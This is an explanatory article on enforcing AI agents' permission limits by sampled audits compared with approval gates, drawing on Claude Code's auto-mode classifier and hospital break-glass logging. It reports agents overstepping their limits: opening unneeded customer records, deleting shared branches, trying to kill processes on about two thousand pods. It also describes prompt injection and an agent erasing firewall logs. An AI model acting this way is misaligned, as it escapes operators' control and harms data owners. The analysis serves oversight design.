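# Enforcing AI Agents' Permission Limits by Sampled, After-the-Fact Audits

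## Permission limits, gates and audits

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, reading files, querying databases and sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. A chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent acts on other systems directly. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing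 share of which carry out actions.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and grants it access. The operator has to set limits on what the agent may access and then enforce them. One way to enforce them is to hold each action until a person or program approves it. The other is to let the agent act, record what it does, check a sample of the records afterwards and impose consequences for any violations found.

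Suppose a shop gives an office agent access to its customer-service mailbox and customer database, and tells it to answer refund requests. On Monday forty customers write in, and the agent answers them all correctly. It also opens forty-six customer records, six of which belong to people who didn't write in. Perhaps it was looking for earlier cases to see how the shop treats late returns.

All forty-six lookups passed the database software's security check, because the agent's account was on the list of accounts that may read customer records. But the shop had given the agent a narrower permission limit, which covered only the records of customers who had asked for a refund. A permission limit is a rule on which systems, data and actions an agent may use, and for what purpose. It can be tighter than what the agent's credentials (its passwords, keys or other means of getting in) technically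 allow. Each of the six extra lookups violated the limit, whether or not any harm came of it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates three things that the example does not distinguish: what an agent can technically do, the role its instructions assign to it, and what it has authority to do. The paper writes *K*<sub>g</sub> for the set of actions that agent *g* can produce given its model, tools, credentials and environment. Here, *P* is the set of actions that the permission limit allows. An ordinary access check allows any action the credentials cover, so it cannot detect when such an action falls outside *P*. The same gap exists between kinds of action. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gives an office example, in which permission to summarise messages should not automatically include permission to send them.

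The cause of a violation can also lie outside the agent. One of Monday's emails might have contained hidden instructions to look up six named people, an attack known as prompt injection. If the log records only which account opened which record, an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent was following injected instructions or acting on its own.

### How agents get their access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by two NIST staff members, describes this as common, both when users hand over passwords and when agents run on a worker's own computer under the worker's login. If the refund clerk lends her account, the agent can open whatever she can, and the database will show her name beside all forty-six lookups. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) favours a more careful arrangement. An assistant keeps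 its own identity but inherits an employee's document-access rights, so the organisation need not write its access rules twice. Each action must then pass a check against both that identity and the authority the employee delegated.

Companies have long used service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. These accounts work tolerably well for conventional software, because a stable program uses the same resources every day and its owner can list them. An agent chooses its tools and records as it works, so its owner is tempted to grant it broad access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives two examples of such access: a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

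Keys and tokens, pieces of data that software presents with each request, also control access. An API key is a secret string that typically gives whoever holds it access to a whole service, and NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Tokens issued under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, can carry an expiry time and a scope. But scopes are still crude: Surapani and colleagues point out that one such as "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose, which documents are relevant or when the task is over. Newer extensions let a token describe a single transaction in detail, but someone still has to translate an instruction such as "answer refund requests" into those details.

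Agents also pass work to other agents. The office agent might start one sub-agent to look up orders and another to draft replies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent delegating a task should grant only the access the subtask requires, which may be as narrow as reading particular rows of a table. Surapani and colleagues describe how context can instead be lost at every step. The first agent summarises the request, the sub-agent receives part of the summary, and the database receives a credential that identifies a running program but not the person who started the work. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They rightly qualify this finding with "if representative".

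Credentials can also be limited to what a task requires. Security engineers call this least privilege, and the idea goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies assigned permissions by job role instead because they could not reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is possible for agents because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text, from which software can work out the necessary permissions when the task is assigned. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. In the shop's case, the token would have covered only forty records, and Monday's six lookups would have failed.

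The argument is strong, and where it applies, an operator should probably follow it in preference to anything described below. But it depends on knowing in advance what the task will need. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This problem arises even with refund requests. One customer writes from an address that the shop does not have on file. Another wants to return a present, but the purchase is in her brother's record. An agent confined to the records of the forty senders could not handle either request, so the shop gives it some extra access, which the agent can use to break the permission limit without meeting any technical obstacle.

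### Stopping the action, or checking it afterwards

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect, such as a person clicking "approve" or a program applying rules. An audit here means checking recorded actions against the permission limit after they have taken effect.

A gate can stop a violation before it happens. If the agent asks to open the record of someone with no request on file, the clerk can refuse, and the record stays closed. But forty-six lookups mean forty-six interruptions, and the agent sits idle until she responds to each one. At some point, using the agent saves her no time over answering the emails herself. A prompt that only asks "allow this action?" gives her little to go on. Surapani and colleagues want it to show the operation, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the alternatives to approving it, which takes longer to read.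 People who face too many prompts also start approving them without reading them.

Software gates remove most of the waiting, but the operator has to decide where to put them. According to Surapani and colleagues, a gate close to the language model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decision than a gate close to the resource. A gate in front of the shop's database receives an account name and a record number, but not whether the customer wrote in, because that information is in the mailbox. The shop could connect the two systems, which may be worth the trouble for refund requests, but it would have to do something similar for each new kind of task, and the gate would still have to handle the brother's record.

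An audit costs the agent no time. The auditor can also look at a whole session at once, with the mail on one side and the lookups on the other, which helps with violations that only show up in sequence. Reading a sensitive file may be fine and sending an email may be fine, while doing the first and then the second is a leak. (A gate can track sequences too, with more machinery.)

By the time of an audit, the agent has already read the six records. Surapani and colleagues observe that logging after the fact supports audits but cannot prevent irreversible effects. If the agent copied one customer's details into a reply to another, an audit can reveal the leak but cannot recall the email. Detection delay, the time between a violation and its discovery, makes this worse because the agent may well open needless records again before anyone discovers the first violation.

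Few operators would choose one method for every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want human approval before high-impact actions, including system resets and the deletion of critical records, and they list auditing after execution as a separate control. Surapani and colleagues propose three tiers. Low-risk reads go ahead under narrow tokens and logging, medium-risk operations face an automatic check at the server, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from a person. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people, not the agent at run time, must decide beforehand which actions are reversible and which need review first, write the decision down and revisit it as conditions change.

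Such schemes tend to put reading in the lightest tier because it changes nothing in the database, yet a breach of confidentiality is about as hard to reverse as anything the office agent could do. Deleting the agent's stored session helps only if the details went nowhere else. A shop that relies on audits for lookups accepts some breaches in return for speed, and it should do so knowingly. Hospitals made a similar tradeoff with their own staff, under conditions described below.

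### What a sampled audit is, and what it is not

A sampled audit checks only a share of an agent's sessions or actions, called the sampling rate. At a rate of 5%, nineteen sessions in twenty go unread. The audit can still give the operator an estimate of how common violations are, provided the sample is representative. The prospect of a check may also discourage violations in the unread sessions, but only if the agent responds to that prospect. Operators can't take this response for granted with an AI agent the way they can with a human clerk.

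Continuous monitoring happens while the session is still running, so it can stop a violation halfway, which no audit can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend it, using software that looks for unusual patterns and triggers an alert or a pause. But six extra lookups among forty legitimate ones may not look unusual, and a monitor tuned to catch them would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

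At a sampling rate of 100%, reviewers read every record, so the only violations they miss are those they fail to recognise. The workload grows with the agent's activity, and agents produce long, repetitive logs. The six agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, but their guidance does not specify what share of the logs people should read.

"Audit" can also mean an outside firm's examination of a company's policies, its division of responsibilities and perhaps its list of access rights. Such an auditor might find that the shop has a sensible rule against needless lookups, and object that the agent's account can read the entire database, but never learn about the six customers. That work may be valuable, but it tests the shop's arrangements without examining what the agent did. *Delegation Rights* comes closer to examining conduct when it proposes that certifiers ask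 whether an agent completes its task within authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record.

### The four parts of an audit regime

To enforce a permission limit by sampled audit, an operator needs a usable log, a way to choose which records to check, a way to recognise violations, and a consequence when it finds one.

The log is the stored record of an agent's actions and the circumstances in which it took them. A trace is the part of the log that covers one session from start to finish, in order. For the shop, a list of the forty-six lookups would not be enough, because the auditor also needs Monday's mail to establish who had written in. The agent must also be unable to alter the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the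 firewall logs, and it does both. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs. In another of their scenarios, the log is intact but misleading. An attacker acts through a trusted purchasing agent, so the entries look legitimate and the attack is discovered late.

The shop could simply pick sessions at random to audit, or it could focus on days when the agent opened more records than it received emails. Focusing on those days would probably turn up more violations per hour of reading, but it would reveal less about the days that looked normal.

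Recognising a violation is harder than it looks in the Monday example. An auditor who flags every record without a matching email will catch the six lookups, but will also flag the brother's record, which was the right one to open. An audit's sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a violation in a record it examines, and its false alarm rate is the share of records without a violation that it flags. Tightening the rule to increase sensitivity usually increases the false alarm rate too.

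The shop could respond to a violation by narrowing the agent's access, switching to a different agent, or disciplining whoever set it up. The six agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats access as something an agent keeps only while it meets set measures of trust. Both limit what the agent can do next. It is much less certain that the threat of either changes what an agent does beforehand, as the threat of dismissal might change what a clerk does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors caution that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. A regulator or a court can also penalise the shop, which has money to lose and can decide to supervise its agent more closely.

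## Coding agents that stopped asking for approval

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. A developer types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Originally, the agent stopped before each command or file change and waited for the developer to approve it.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the system that replaced those prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. It attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, its term for users' habit of approving prompts without reading them.

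Many developers had already turned off some or all approval prompts. Claude Code has a bypass mode that disables every prompt, and its flag has "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A safer alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But developers have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

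### A classifier in place of the developer

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which software makes most approval decisions. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called it a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans.

The agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits later through version control. Users can add narrow rules that allow other actions, such as running a code formatter. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, goes to a classifier, a second language model that labels each action as allowed or blocked before it runs.

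The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removed the contents because they can contain prompt injections. A separate scan checks what the agent reads for injections and adds a warning if it finds one.

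In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. Its credentials allowed this, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Auto mode would block the command, because its classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In effect, the classifier infers a permission limit from the conversation and applies it to each action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

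Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 dangerous actions the agent really attempted and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many of the real dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

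In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. An auditor reading the trace the next day would face the same ambiguity, but could ask the user what they meant.

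Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% does not replace the 17% measured on the 52 real actions, because the artificial attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas most of the real actions came from an agent trying too hard to help.

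### What a 97% approval rate shows

Judging a gate requires knowing how many of the harmful actions it stops, so these approval rates alone don't show that the prompts were useless. If only one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99% of all actions. The classifier itself lets through 99.6% of harmless actions, which is not evidence that it works badly.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. An outside research firm recruited them, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction,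 110 got past both.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But they approved about five in six even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and developers working on their own projects may well be more careful. Anthropic was also gathering evidence for a change to its own product.

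Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and a language model graded the harm. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that auto mode probably catches more than a typical user clicking through prompts.

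An approval prompt can be worth showing even if reviewers miss most harmful actions. If a share *p* of prompts concern a harmful action, reviewers refuse a share *s* of those, and each refusal prevents a loss *L*, then a prompt saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average. It is worth showing if this exceeds the cost of the interruption. Assume that one prompt in a thousand concerns a harmful action and that reviewers refuse 13.6% of those, as the testers did. If the harm is a deleted customer database that costs $50,000 to restore, each prompt saves $6.80 on average, far more than ten seconds of a developer's time is worth. If the harm is the loss of a scratch file worth $100, each prompt saves about a cent, which is less than the developer's time is worth.

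With the classifier's 89%, the database prompt would save $44.50 and the developer would not have to read anything. The experiment therefore gives a good reason to replace the reviewer, but no reason to remove the gate and rely on audits. Anthropic kept the gate for the commands most likely to cause damage.

How carefully people review a request also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Many rejections are probably about coding style rather than safety, but they show that developers read and push back when the agent asks about something substantial. An operator who wants meaningful human approval might therefore ask for it once, for the plan, instead of for each of the fifty commands that follow.

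### From approving to supervising

Developers were changing how they oversaw the agent before auto mode existed. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its API, through which other companies build on its models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

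Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same result under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They let about 91 in 100 turns run without interrupting, and the data cannot show whether anyone was watching those turns. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

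In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Apart from some of the "excessive" cases, these reasons have little to do with permission limits. A developer who is very good at noticing that the agent is fixing the wrong bug can still miss that it has used a credential meant for another task.

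Supervision also requires someone to be present while the agent works. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, now uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its staff review the finished code in the morning. Someone has to read the trace to learn which files the agent opened or which commands it tried, because even a thorough review of the code can reveal nothing about them.

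Anthropic found that people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks on its API, and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval for every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The data support the advice on approval, but monitoring and intervention depend on tools and records that many organisations lack.

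### Fewer approvals, incomplete records

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 21% let AI take such actions without being able to see and audit everything their agents do.

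TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* attributes the survey to Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches and so has an interest in finding that customers lack control. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents seem to rate themselves generously. When asked only whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data, 84% said yes.

Another finding from the same survey may be worse for auditing. Only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least common choice. Without a written permission limit, an auditor has nothing to compare even a perfect log with. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

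Other surveys also suggest a shortage of audits, although their questions differ. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 26% said people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a survey by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, in which 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

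### Actions that still need a gate

Anthropic has made auto mode the default, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers use) themselves. In one long session at the company, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which its software runs, and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier blocked the commands. If they had run, an audit the next morning would have found a complete record of the damage but could not have prevented it.

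Sending data outside the organisation needs a check beforehand for the same reason. Anthropic now includes leaks of code or secrets among the actions that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to send such material has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The default rules also block the agent from disabling logging or changing its own permission settings. These actions may do no immediate harm, but an operator who relies on audits has particular reason to block them.

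Requiring approval only for irreversible actions need not interrupt people often. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its API were irreversible. Developers might read approval prompts if they saw one for every hundred they used to see. However, a language model judged the actions one by one, so it could have missed harmful sequences.

Reading remains the difficult case, as it was for the office agent. In the design Anthropic first described, file reads skip the classifier, though the company has since added rules on where the agent may access and share sensitive data. When a read goes unchecked, the operator can discover it only from the log.

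## Hospital records: access first, review later

Hospitals have long relied on logs to find out which staff read which records. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes the usual arrangement, in which many more employees can open a given patient's record than have a clinical or operational reason to, and the hospital keeps an access log in the hope of catching misuse later. Nothing stops an employee from looking up her neighbour's test results, just as nothing stopped the office agent from opening six extra customer records.

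Hospitals allow access first and review it later partly because staff move around faster than anyone can update the access rules. Residents and medical students can change departments every week. Wrongly refusing access can also injure someone. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, states that in a crisis, having the information matters more than privacy.

### The emergency override

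Some hospitals set tighter limits, such as restricting staff to patients in their own department, and add an emergency override. The override lets a user exceed normal access immediately, on condition that the system records the access and someone reviews it later. It is also known as "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm.

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man at night. The doctor on duty needs to know what medicines he takes, but his record belongs to a heart clinic where she doesn't work. When she tries to open it, the software warns her that she has no registered connection with this patient and that the hospital checks such accesses. She chooses a reason from a menu or types one. The record opens immediately, without anyone's approval, and the system logs her name, the patient, the time and her reason. Some days later a privacy officer reviews the entry,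 finds that the man was admitted that night and closes the case. If she had opened her former husband's record when he wasn't being treated, the officer would have started disciplinary proceedings.

Anyone willing to type something can get past the warning, but it is useful in the later review. The doctor can't claim that she opened the record by accident, and the officer can check the specific reason she gave against the night's admissions.

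In the United States, the later steps are legal duties under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Hospitals must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data. They must also regularly review records of that activity, such as audit logs and access reports, and apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break their security policies. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the logging duty as covering who accessed a patient's record, what they did and when. That list doesn't include why. The rule's long-standing text doesn't set a sampling rate, so each hospital has to decide how much of the log to read.

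### Overrides that became routine

An override is easy to review if staff seldom use it. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study of access control in which staff used self-authorisation, another name for the override, to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 12,298 people who did so made up about 45% of all users.

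Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was too large and the reasons in it were either stock phrases from a menu or too vague to test. Something similar happened with approval prompts in Claude Code. A doctor who sees the same warning several times a shift will probably pick whichever reason is quickest to select, leaving the privacy officer thousands of identical entries to review.

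Where staff had given informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg could also use the log to start working out what access people needed for their ordinary work, so that the hospital could grant it without an override. An operator can learn from an agent's log in the same way. If the office agent exceeds its permission limit twenty times a week because customers ask about presents that relatives bought, the shop should rewrite the limit. Otherwise its auditors will spend their time on accesses that everyone agrees were fine.

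### Reading only the unexplained accesses

Even ordinary access produces more entries than people can read. In one week at the University of Michigan Health System, Fabbri and LeFevre counted about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Many were repeats, leaving about 500,000 different employee-patient pairs. If a reviewer needed two minutes to judge each pair, reviewing one week's log would take more than 400 people working full-time for a week, and reviewing a 5% sample would take about 21.

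Fabbri and LeFevre used the hospital's other data to explain most of the accesses. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record and the appointments table lists an appointment between them, the appointment explains the access. The same rule, which they call an explanation template, covers every doctor and every appointment. Formally, a template is a path through the database from the patient in a log entry to the user in the same entry. An appointment between Alice and another doctor doesn't explain Dr Dave's access, because the path doesn't reach him. A path can have several steps, as in their example of a surgeon who opened Alice's record because Dr Dave had referred her to him for an operation.

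A few handwritten templates explained 90% of all accesses. They covered appointments, visits and documents that linked the patient to the user, as well as any earlier access by the same user to the same record. Earlier access explained most of these cases. Appointments, visits and documents together explained only about 11% of users' first logged accesses to a record. Hospitals book appointments with doctors, so the nurses who work with those doctors appear in the log without a booking of their own.

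To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred from the log who worked with whom. For each patient whose record two employees both opened, the method adds 1/*n*² to the strength of their tie, where *n* is the number of people who opened that record. If two employees share one record opened by three people in total and another opened only by the two of them, their tie is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. A record opened by fifty people adds almost nothing. Software then grouped staff who had strong ties to one another. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another combined psychiatric staff with medical students, some of whom were on rotation there that week. A nurse's access then counted as explained if someone in her group had an appointment with the patient.

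Fabbri and LeFevre built the groups from six days of the log and tested them on the seventh, when the templates explained over 94% of accesses. If that day was typical, up to 270,000 accesses a week would remain unexplained, so the hospital would still have to sample. Sampling only the unexplained accesses at the same rate as the full log would require about one-seventeenth as many reviews, with the same chance of catching any violation among them. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), Fabbri and LeFevre later added patients' diagnoses as a further source of explanations.

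Violations can be missing from the pile, because an access can have an explanation and still be improper. To check for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. Over 90% of the first accesses that the group-based templates explained were real. This is a lenient test, since people who snoop don't choose patients at random. If a nurse looked up a neighbour out of curiosity, the templates could explain the access if the neighbour was seeing a doctor in her group. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda, Malin and colleagues, 2018) reports that hospitals often write audit rules to catch staff who open the records of relatives and co-workers, but that researchers had hardly studied whether such rules work.

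The method would suit the refund agent well. If a customer's email quotes an order number and the order leads to her brother's record, the auditor would no longer flag that lookup by mistake. However, the path starts with an email, which a stranger could write. If an attacker's message names six customers and tells the agent to look them up, all six lookups would count as explained under a careless template. The shop would have to build its templates on data that outsiders can't supply, or at least require that the order number and the sender both match its own files.

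### What a warning email did

The hospital still has to respond to the violations it finds. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested about the mildest response, a warning email. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. That same night, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified the access, knew of no work-related purpose for it and regarded it as a privacy violation, while the other 225 received nothing. The hospital disciplined all 444 employees, but only after the trial was over.

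| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

Jiang and colleagues call this a nonrandomised trial, although their methods section describes the warned employees as "randomly selected". They don't explain how the hospital chose them, so the two groups may have differed from the start, though a modest difference could hardly explain a gap of 38 percentage points. The result also calls for caution because the trial took place at a single institution and one of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. In addition, the methods section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from a different paper.

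The result provides little evidence about sampling. The monitoring system flagged every unauthorised access it recognised and the email arrived within hours, so an employee who received one had good reason to expect the hospital to notice the next time too. With a 5% sample and a month's delay, most violators would never receive a warning, and how well a small chance of punishment deters people is a question for deterrence theory. Everyone in the trial had also already broken the rules once, so it can't show whether the monitoring discouraged first violations. It also can't show whether an AI agent would respond to a warning.

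Of the 326 repeat violations by unwarned staff, 313 involved the same patient as before. Fabbri and LeFevre's repeat-access template would count each of those as explained by the earlier visit, so an auditor who missed the first violation would probably miss the rest. Blocking each employee from that patient's record after the first violation would have prevented 96% of the repeats, without relying on anyone's response to a warning. An operator can block an agent in the same way, though an agent's violations may not cluster on one record as those of curious people do.

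### When an action can safely come before the check

Hospitals arrived at this arrangement out of practical need. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, developed a theory of the general idea, which he called optimistic access control. His example is an employee with a deadline who comes in early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. She knows how to repair the file, but her account doesn't allow it and the system administrator isn't there. Povey calls such an action questionable, meaning that it may well be legitimate but needs privileges the user doesn't normally have. An optimistic system allows questionable actions, which a conventional system would refuse, and lets the administrator decide afterwards whether they were reasonable. It still blocks actions that the rules class as dangerous.

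Povey attached strict conditions to this freedom:

- The system must authenticate each user, so that it can attribute every action to someone.
- Only an administrator may decide which users can perform which operations.
- Each operation must have a certified reverse, which returns the data to a valid state.
- Each operation must write to an append-only log (one that users can add to but not change) everything needed to reconstruct and reverse it.

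He also assumed that users are generally trustworthy and that questionable actions are rare. The Norwegian logs show how easily the second assumption can fail, and whether the first holds depends on the setting. *Optimistic Access Control for the Smart Home*, by Malkin, Luo and colleagues, revives the idea for families, whose members can get access to devices and data without prior approval but under one another's oversight. It relies on the trust that already exists between people who live together. An operator has no such relationship with a newly installed agent, so the remaining conditions matter more.

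Povey suggests health care as a good setting for optimistic control because the work is collaborative and urgent. But he designed his conditions to keep data correct, and the typical hospital violation is a breach of confidentiality. The emergency override satisfies his conditions on attribution and logging but not the one on reversal, because nobody can make an employee forget a neighbour's diagnosis. Hospitals accept this because refusing access can also do irreversible harm. A doctor who can't see an unconscious patient's record might give him a drug that reacts with his heart medicine. When an agent handles refunds, a delay takes up some staff time and tries a customer's patience, so the hospital's justification doesn't apply. The agent's operator has to consider each kind of action separately.

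Editing a document is the action best suited to later review. If the agent works under its own identity and the system keeps every earlier version, an auditor can see who made a change and restore the old text. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system worked in much the same way, copying a file before a user changed it and keeping what it needed to restore the file. Povey also identified the main weakness, which is that others can act on the changed version in the meantime. Restoring strict permissions on a password file doesn't undo what an intruder did while they were loose. If the agent puts a wrong price in the shop's catalogue on Monday and an auditor corrects it on Thursday, the shop has three days of orders at that price. An auditor can fully reverse an edit only before anyone relies on it, which is possible with a draft that stays private until someone publishes it but not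 with a live price list.

The operator can't undo a read by restoring the file, and deleting the agent's stored session comes close to undoing it only while the information has gone no further. Checking outgoing messages before they are sent therefore makes it much safer to let an agent read files without prior approval. The check has to cover everything the agent sends out, including web searches and calls to outside tools, because an agent can disclose a customer's address by searching for it. If an outside company hosts the model, that company already has the contents, and the operator needs it to delete them too. Replacing exposed passwords and keys makes the old ones useless, but the operator has no similar remedy for an exposed medical history.

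Sending data outside the shop fails the test because it can't recall a message. Povey's conditions therefore require a gate for this action, however good the audits are.

### The override as a target

Emergency access that is always available to staff is also available to anyone who steals their credentials. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue that companies which keep powerful accounts ready for emergencies often bring about the incidents they fear. Their example is a breach at Microsoft through an old test account that had far more privileges than it needed. That account wasn't set up for emergencies, so the case is better evidence against forgotten privileges in general. The paper also promotes a design by AlienGiraffe, the company where two of its authors work. The argument still applies to agents, because an attacker who plants instructions in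 an email doesn't need to steal credentials if the agent can invoke the override itself.

Bistolfi and colleagues would keep the override but give the emergency account no permanent permissions. The account must request temporary permissions, which several authorised people must approve. These expire automatically after a short period, and activating them immediately alerts the security team. The alert shortens the detection delay from weeks to minutes, and the expiry limits what an intruder can do in that time.

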